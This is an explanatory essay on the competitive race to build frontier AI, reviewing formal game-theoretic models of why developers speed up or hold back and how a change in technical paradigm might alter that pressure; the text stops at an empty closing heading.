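# Whether the AI race can be slowed, and how the choice of technical paradigm affects it

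## What is meant by a race and by a technical paradigm

The AI race is the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baidu and Tencent. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable at the time. Some participants have asked for a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and an essay that September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The open questions are whether anything can reduce the pressure to go fast, and whether a different technical approach to AI would reduce it, increase it or have no effect.

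### Who competes, and for what

The companies compete for customers, investors and a small pool of researchers, whom they hire away from one another with pay packages that can run to millions of dollars. The two governments want economic growth and military strength. The US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2024 a congressional commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). China's government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

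Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, could turn a small lead into a lasting one. If a developer's systems speed up its research, the better systems that result speed it up again, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of closing. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that this loop could in principle make progress faster than exponential. They add that the automation has only just begun, and that it is unknown when frictions would slow it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could keep its advantage, because rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. A system that would overwhelm anyone using today's AI might also fail to overwhelm a rival who is one step behind.

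Whether AI development is a race depends on how the word is defined. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, follow economists in defining a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever develops the technology first. Such a race needs no finish line, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, which requires a definite goal (so there is no race for GDP) and competitors driven mainly by the wish to reach it first. They concluded in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way by this definition. Their reasons were that governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models had open weights, which means that anyone with the hardware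 could run or modify them.

Those are reasons to doubt that states were racing. They are weaker reasons to doubt that companies were, because a company can publish its weights and lose staff to a rival and still earn more by arriving first. The doubt about states may not last either. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, starts from the expectation that the American–Chinese contest will probably intensify as AGI comes nearer. It is therefore more useful to define a race broadly, as a contest in which arriving earlier than rivals itself brings a reward. Askell and colleagues concede that even this definition is only assumed to fit AI, since in many markets latecomers do better by learning from the pioneer's research and mistakes.

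People also use "race" without distinguishing between how fast a developer does research, how soon it releases the results and how little it spends on safety. These can change independently. A developer can keep a finished model from the public for months while using it to build the next one, which delays release without slowing research. Two developers can hold each other to the same safety tests and still compete fully on capability. Pacing means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. It depends on the speed of research, so a promise to delay releases does not achieve it.

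Research speed affects safety work, but people disagree about whether faster research helps or hurts it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. The opposing argument is that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so slowing frontier development slows safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many of the dangers require laws, treaties and institutions, which better models do little to speed up. This is a good answer for political problems, but for technical ones, slower development gives researchers more time with each generation while delaying their access to more capable systems, and the argument alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

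### Why each developer goes fast

The usual argument for continuing to develop AI is that if we don't build it, somebody else will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, puts the argument this way before rejecting the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma. A table makes the reasoning exact. Two developers, A and B, each choose to go slow or fast, and each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to set out the position they argue against, and only their ranking matters.

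| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by going slow. Going fast is better for A in either case, and the same holds for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both went slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Competitive pressure is the expected loss to a developer or country from going slower while its rivals do not. In this table it is 2, because a player facing a fast rival gets 2 by going fast and 0 by going slow.

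The prisoner's dilemma is one form of collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each expects to do better by not holding back. Some of these problems benefit the public, as Askell and colleagues point out. In a price war, for example, customers pay less. Others harm people outside the competition. In older industries such as pharmaceuticals, they suggest, regulation, legal liability and customers' demands have made companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which keeps competition from pushing safety below a certain level. They think those forces are weaker for AI.

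The table leaves out the possibility that fast development ends in a disaster for everyone. Suppose a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by L, whoever caused it, and that there is no chance of one if both go slow, a 10 percent chance if one goes fast and a 20 percent chance if both do. (The percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) A developer that goes fast alone now expects 4 − 0.1L, its slow rival expects −0.1L, and two fast developers expect 2 − 0.2L each. As long as L is below 10, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Once L passes 20, going slow is better whatever the other does. Between 10 and 20, the better choice depends on the rival. At L = 15, a developer facing a slow rival expects 3 from going slow and 2.5 from going fast, so it goes slow. If the rival goes fast, it expects −1.5 from going slow and −1 from going fast, so it goes fast.

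This is a trust dilemma. It is stable for both sides to go slow or for both to go fast, since neither gains by switching alone, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In the example, a developer should go slow if it thinks the chance that its rival will also go slow is above 2 − 0.1L, which is 80 percent when L is 12 and 20 percent when L is 18. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence has this form, and that the worse a race would be for both, the less certain each needs to be that the other will hold back. It also shows how a state that fears disaster can still decide to build. A state would do so if it thought that building carried a 10 percent chance of losing control of its system, that holding back carried a 20 percent chance of China building one, and that the two outcomes were equally bad.

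Whether developers still face a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the loss also reaches a developer that races alone. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower only the payoff for both going fast, from 2 to 1, fast remains the better choice in every case. If they also lower the lone racer's payoff, from 4 to 3, going slow does equally well against a slow rival but still does worse against a fast one. So a company that trusts itself to be careful once it is ahead will still see a prisoner's dilemma, however dangerous it thinks a contest between two reckless developers would be. Somebody who thinks the danger is small may see no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both take the unsafe option do better in any single round than two who both play safe. They would have done better by both playing safe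 throughout only if the maximum risk that builds up over the game exceeds about 13 percent. In the fuller models of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), cooperation also becomes possible once the shared danger is included.

### What a technical paradigm is

A technical paradigm is a shared basic method of building AI. The current one is to train a large language model on a large amount of text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score.

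The current paradigm developed in stages, starting with deep learning, which uses networks of many layers of simple numerical units. These networks learn from examples what programmers once had to write out by hand. Deep learning became the main approach in the field after 2012, when a network named AlexNet won a contest at recognising objects in photographs. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that relates all the words of a passage to one another in parallel, so that developers could train on far more text by adding chips. The language models built on it could continue a text but did not reliably do what a user asked. To correct this, developers had people compare answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used its predictions as the score for training the language model by reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this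 method to make ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

Reasoning models followed, starting in 2024. These models write out long intermediate steps before answering. Developers trained them by reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. They tend to do better when each answer uses more compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model). Most recently, developers have built agents, which are models that run code and operate other software over many steps, and have used them for AI research.

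Each of these stages built on the one before. A research agent of 2026 typically still runs on a transformer, which is a deep network, and has usually been trained on human preferences. These stages could be counted as five paradigms or as one. For competition, the count matters less than how much value a developer's data centres, training code, staff skills and safety methods designed for its existing systems keep after a change. The move to reasoning models preserved most of that value, but a method that didn't need huge amounts of text, or huge data centres, would preserve less of it.

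Algorithmic progress, the more ordinary kind of improvement, lowers the compute needed for a given capability while the basic method stays the same. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The number needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance has since fallen about threefold a year, according to the studies that Genewein and colleagues review, and one estimate for modern models is about sixfold. At those rates, the same result takes 1/27 or 1/216 as much compute after three years. Most of the gain comes from many small changes, and only a little from breakthroughs like the transformer. Because the trend has been fairly steady for a decade, developers and governments can plan around it, which they cannot do with a paradigm that nobody has found yet.

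The boundary between a new paradigm and a gain in efficiency is not sharp, since the transformer counts as both. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless treat the further scaling of AGI and a paradigm shift as separate routes to superintelligence that might proceed in parallel. Some researchers want a new paradigm for safety rather than speed. Yoshua Bengio, for example, proposes a Scientist AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

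A new paradigm could change competitive pressure through five channels, and it need not push all of them the same way.

1. The cost of entry is what a newcomer has to spend on compute, data and staff to reach the frontier. It limits how many developers can compete.
2. The safety tax is the extra time, money or lost performance that making a system safe costs its developer.
3. The reward for being first is how much more the first developer to reach a capability gains than the second, and for how long.
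4. Mutual observability is how well rivals can tell what the others are building and how far along they are.
5. Suddenness is the size of the jump in capability from one system to the next. A large jump gives rivals and governments little warning, and it can put one developer years ahead overnight.

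## Models of why each developer speeds up

In the previous section's table, a developer can choose only between slow and fast, and the payoffs are given. Formal models derive the payoffs from conditions that are measurable in principle, such as how far ahead the leader is, how many rivals it has and how much a month's head start is worth. The models also differ on how speed reduces safety. In some, a developer goes faster by skipping precautions, while in others its capability research moves too fast for safety research to catch up.

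### How a close rival limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The team's enmity towards its rivals, e, ranges from 0, when it does not care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

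Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader's capability is higher by Δ, which is its lead, and it chooses safety s. The follower can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ. If it goes just below, its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower expects s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

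s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1, because taking more precautions would lose it the race and taking fewer would add risk without any benefit. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A team level with its rival takes no precautions, while a team whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe.

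More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, the most capable of n teams leads the second by µ/(n + 1) on average. Capability can add as much as µ to a team's score, while skipping every precaution adds 1, so a larger µ means capability matters more relative to skipping precautions.

More information also increases the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, depending on what the teams know about one another.

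| Setting | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly raises its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind has to respond. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and on enmity. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement, an effect the model leaves out.

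The choice of technical approach enters this model through µ. A higher µ always lowers the risk, and the technology largely determines µ, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. A lower safety tax would have a similar effect. The model cannot represent faster research, because each team's capability is fixed from the start and a team can speed up only by skipping precautions.

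### When unsafe development spreads

A race that lasts for years gives developers time to watch each other and to earn money along the way. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this as a game of many rounds with two moves, SAFE and UNSAFE. It has these parameters:

- W is the number of rounds that a player needs to reach the goal if it always plays SAFE.
- s is the speed of an UNSAFE player (the letter stood for safety in the previous model). A SAFE player has speed 1, so an UNSAFE player with s = 1.5 finishes in two thirds of the time.
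- c is the cost of precautions, which only SAFE players pay.
- b is the benefit for being fastest in a single round, and B is the much larger prize for reaching the goal first. Players who tie share them.
- p_r is the probability that a player who is always UNSAFE suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. A player who is UNSAFE half of the time runs half this risk.
- p_fo is the probability in each round that somebody detects unsafe play, in which case the player earns nothing for that round.

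Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some players always play SAFE, others always play UNSAFE, and the rest start with SAFE and then repeat their opponent's previous move.

When the goal is near, the prize outweighs everything else, so the prize alone is enough to find the important boundaries. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, for example, the prize is worth 100 per round, while the benefit b of a single round is 4. Two SAFE players share B over W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two UNSAFE players share the same prize in less time and earn s times as much per round, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. Safe play is therefore better for both when s(1 − p_r) is below 1, or equivalently when p_r is above 1 − 1/s.

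Safe play needs a higher risk than that to spread, because an UNSAFE player who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be either, a SAFE player gets half the prize in one case and nothing in the other. An UNSAFE player gets the whole prize in one case and half in the other, which is three times as much, and gets it s times as fast. Safe play does better only if 3s(1 − p_r) is below 1. Between the two boundaries, where

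1 − 1/s < p_r < 1 − 1/(3s),

everyone would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe play spreads. With s = 1.5, this zone runs from a risk of 33 percent to one of 78 percent. In the simulations unsafe play took over at a risk of 60 percent and safe play at 90 percent. If cutting corners tripled a player's speed, the zone would run from 67 to 89 percent.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only inside this zone. Above it, players are careful out of self-interest, and below it they all earn more by taking the risk, so a safety rule would reduce their welfare. That last conclusion is weak as advice to governments because the model includes only the players' earnings. By that measure, at s = 1.5, a 30 percent chance of disaster is worth accepting for 50 percent more speed. The zone's boundaries stay the same if the setback also hits the other players, but the calculation still leaves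 out people outside the race.

When the goal is far away, the earnings of each round matter more than the prize, and careful players do better as long as the risk of a setback or of detection is high enough. Players who copy their opponent's last move resist unsafe play better than those who are always safe if detection is rare, but worse if it is common. Developers may thus be careful while they think AGI is decades away and stop being careful once they think it is close, even if nothing else changes.

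### Racing when the expected value is negative

A setback in that game costs the players their earnings, but many AI researchers worry about a catastrophe in which everybody would lose everything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies conditions under which this danger does not make companies hold back. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

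They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. To use invented numbers, suppose AGI carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe whoever builds it, a catastrophe costs each firm 20, and the winner otherwise gains 10. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a firm that stays out while a rival wins expects −0.4 × 20 = −8. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it 0, but if it believes that somebody will, it does better by trying to win. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may be why some firms call for industry-wide rules while they invest billions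 in going faster.

Whether it helps to limit firms' resources also depends on how many firms there are. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources also let them spend more on safety, so a cap on chips or computing power would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Above that number, extra resources increase the danger and a cap reduces it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a public project that puts safety first also helps, because private firms would respond to it by becoming more cautious.

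*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way. It therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying now with deploying later, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. This holds only if a developer's own restraint does not change the danger. In the previous section's example, each developer that sped up added 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and a large enough loss made going slow the better choice. A developer's reason to hold back therefore depends on how much of the total danger it can remove by itself.

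### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify this. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

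The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. The sum of this rate over the whole period is the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later stage. One year of research at the normal rate reduces later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Going slower gives this knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also adds months with systems that are already dangerous. Delay reduces the total danger only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, as it does with Gan's numbers.

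Each developer tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The second discounts the payoff, which arrives after T months, at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. In the bracket, Π is a commercial prize, p is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is what the developer has at the end even if it loses. A head start raises p, because each month ahead multiplies the developer's odds against a given rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly a lead affects who wins. With Gan's value of 0.075, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level.

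How fast developers go depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, which limits every competitor at once, another month of delay is worth accepting as long as V is at least r. The prize does not affect this choice, because somebody wins it at any speed.

A developer that chooses alone compares different quantities. With N developers, its own speed contributes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a month of delay saves it V/N. The same month costs it r, plus κ(N − 1)π/N in lost odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition under which it accepts the delay:

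V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. This is 33 times the 0.25 percent at which the common rule stops. The table shows what follows. Its second row describes developers who still compete for the prize but count all the hazard that their own research adds. (The 37 months in that row come from putting Gan's figures into the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

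| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, each counting all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Such an extreme cut in research makes the takeoff period only about four times as long. This is because installed compute keeps doubling every six months, so a slow developer has far more compute by the later stages. A shared rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

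Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent, 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. The share of this gap due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes, the contest and the uncounted hazard, multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of its hazard behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including its gain in the contest. Neither cause alone produces anything close to 50 percent research.

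### How far the result depends on its inputs

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and are not estimates. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into research, and chose κ to produce this share. The model therefore predicts how differently a common rule would act if racing took 18 months and was that dangerous, not that racing takes 18 months. The large role of the contest is also partly built in, because Gan attributes to it whatever speed the other causes cannot explain.

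That role depends most on the assumed level of danger. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 points, and the contest's average share of it falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, the calibration fails. At 10 percent, a month of delay at racing speed would lower the cumulative hazard by only 0.63 percent, and three developers would refuse to delay a month for less than 0.75 percent even with no prize to compete for. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous than the average future. But anyone who thought the risk at full speed was that low would have to conclude that developers would go fast even without a contest.

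Changing κ alone has a large effect. If the contest is half as decisive, racing developers use 8 percent of their compute for research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, they use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 percent. The length of the takeoff period makes less difference to the common rule, which takes 84 months when racing takes 36. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, however, developers don't choose 50 percent research at any value of κ. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so rushing through them avoids more exposure, and with κ at its usual value developers go as fast as they can.

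All of this assumes that safety research makes progress if it has more time. If it made none, slowing down would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone. If safety research is more productive than assumed, racing developers speed up and lose 26 to 34 percent of the gain in safety.

### One developer's restraint

If one of the three developers cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, Gan calculates that its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the improvement comes from the hazard that the restrained developer no longer adds, since Gan's figures imply a chance of about 61 percent even without a reaction from its rivals. A developer that cuts its research only to 10 percent achieves a similar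 share, 30 percent, of the benefit of a common rule at that level.

The models disagree about how rivals would react when one developer holds back. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more caution. In Gan's model, they may slow down or speed up after a small act of restraint, depending on how large the prize is relative to what a losing developer keeps. With three developers, the other two slow down if the prize is more than three times what a loser keeps and speed up if it is less. In Gan's scenario the prize is exactly three times as large, so a small cut by one developer doesn't change the others' speed. A large cut slows them down, because a developer that has already fallen far behind has little chance of winning left for them to take.

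A voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would not hold in this model, because each would gain by breaking it. An agreement that leaves research speed to each company, as the White House Accord of September 2026 does, would not slow them either.

### Publishing everything at once

Besides a common rule, Gan finds one arrangement that slows the race, in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. All developers then work from the same frontier, so research by one brings forward the arrival date equally for all of them, and nobody can get ahead. A developer that contributes a third of the research accounts for a third of the total effect on both the shared arrival date and the shared hazard, so it faces the same balance between the two as the whole industry does. It therefore stops at V = r, as it would under the common rule.

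The argument is valid, but it applies only if developers publish every finding immediately. A developer that delays publication has a head start for the length of the delay, and part of the contest returns. Private research has the same effect. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model omits the harm people could do by misusing what developers publish, because the catastrophe it covers is a loss of control over AI. Companies usually use "openness" to mean releasing an AI model's weights, which is much less than publishing every finding the day it is made.

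A further difficulty is that, in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams with equal and known capabilities take no precautions, because either can still win by skipping them. Publication gives developers the same knowledge, but it slows them down only if none of them can privately use that knowledge faster than the others, for instance by owning more chips or skipping tests before a release. Gan rules out such advantages by assuming that all developers arrive on the same date.

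### The effect of more competitors

In most of these models, more competitors make a race more dangerous, but for different reasons. Extra competitors narrow the gap between the two best teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Firms that split a fixed pool of resources spend more of it on speed in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own compute, and the danger rises because each developer takes a smaller share of the hazard into account and has more rivals from whom to win the prize. In that model, two developers put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance, and four put in 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance.

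There are exceptions. Gan's figures are for an industry whose total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, having more developers can lead each one to do less research, though the total danger still rose with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated, from one to five. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and they rarely win against many others. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a 4.7 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

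The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All of them assume that being first brings a large reward and that speed reduces safety, and it is not surprising that more rivals do harm under those assumptions. They also leave out what customers gain from competition, so they can support the claim that a merger would make a race safer, but not that it would be good overall.

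### What models can and cannot show

A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and sometimes that an attractive argument does not hold. In these models, for example, even a great danger leads companies to slow down by themselves only if a company's own restraint removes a good part of that danger, which it may not do when there are many competitors.

Nobody has estimated the main parameters of these models from data, so we can't use them to determine how strong competitive pressure is among real developers. Even if we knew exactly how fast developers were racing, we could infer only the product of κ and π from Gan's model, so we couldn't distinguish a large prize that depends little on timing from a small one that depends on it heavily. To do that, we would have to measure how much revenue or investment a developer gains by releasing a given capability a month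 before its rivals.

The models also simplify how developers decide. The players in each model agree on how dangerous AI is, but real companies disagree. In Gan's model, developers choose one speed and keep it for the whole period. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can adjust their speed at every date, so they can respond to what a rival has just done.

None of these models includes the discovery of a new technical paradigm. They treat the technology as fixed and represent it with a few numbers, such as how much skill matters relative to cutting corners or how much speed a developer gains by being unsafe. A new paradigm that made it cheap to enter the race would add competitors, which increases the danger in most of these models. If its methods were also easy to copy, a head start would be worth less, which reduces the danger.

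## Models of when rivals hold back

In Gan's model, a developer cannot make its slowdown conditional on its rivals slowing down too, or speed up again if they don't. When self-interested companies can see and respond to each other's moves, they sometimes hold back without a regulator or a formal agreement.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the risk may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.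 If the leader pauses above the threshold, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

Until then, racing makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race. Development costs nothing, so only the shared danger gives a firm a reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, they follow these rules:

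- A firm that is behind races until it has caught up.
- The leader picks the best moment to stop, or to slow to the speed of the threshold, and lets the other firm draw level. If safety is too far behind, it never stops.
- Two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because a long pause would cost them growth while the danger continued.

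To see when each behaviour can last, take two level firms on the threshold and suppose that the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without any danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and λ to the danger, and both firms do at least as well by pacing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

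Pacing cannot last below this boundary, because either firm can race alone and do at least as well as if both raced. Even above it, a firm may refuse to slow down for a rival that always races. A leader that slows from 1 to g gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, while its rival's progress costs it β whether or not it slows. The leader gains from slowing only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

If the hazard rises with distance, λ stands for the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The table gives the three regions for α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. A behaviour is stable if neither firm can gain by departing from it.

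| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3. Two level firms on the threshold each expect 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, measured against their current rate of profit. If one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind, the leader expects 0.345 from racing at once. If the leader holds back, the formulas give it about 0.370 when the follower catches up and then paces too, but only 0.340 when the follower keeps racing. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do once they are level.

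This is a trust dilemma, like the first section's example, but here the range of hazards in which it arises has a definite width, (1 − g)β. The range exists only because a rival's progress harms the firm. Without that harm, the two boundaries would coincide, and the firm would not have to guess what its rival will do.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous when the hazard depends on distance, but this effect is weaker in the model. Even so, racing remains stable when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, provided the hazard rises in proportion to distance and does so slowly enough. Impatience favours racing because the worst danger comes late in a race and an impatient firm gives it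 little weight, but it makes no difference if the hazard is the same at every distance.

A greater hazard also favours pacing, so a safer technical paradigm could make firms more likely to race. In the example, a paradigm that cut the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 would leave racing as the only stable behaviour. Two firms that had been pacing without any danger would then race and face some danger. A paradigm that made safety research faster would instead favour pacing.

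Each firm can also threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing. This threat sustains pacing only where both firms already prefer pacing to racing, so it does not lower the boundary of 0.5. The cooperation that firms would choose is also not always safe. If they are patient enough, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### What rivals cannot see

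In the setup so far, each firm knows exactly how capable the other is. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see only their older capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains ground on its rival during the lag, and keeps that gain even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

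Below the lower boundary, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at or above the upper boundary it can last with any lag. Between the two, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. Firms that are only slightly better off pacing can therefore tolerate almost no secrecy.

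A company can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator work inside the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability leads teams to take more risks. Each team sets its level of safety once and cannot respond to a rival later. Here, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response helps restrain the rival. Transparency about capabilities should therefore help companies that can respond to each other over time, but may do harm in a final sprint in which they cannot.

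### What makes a company trust its rivals

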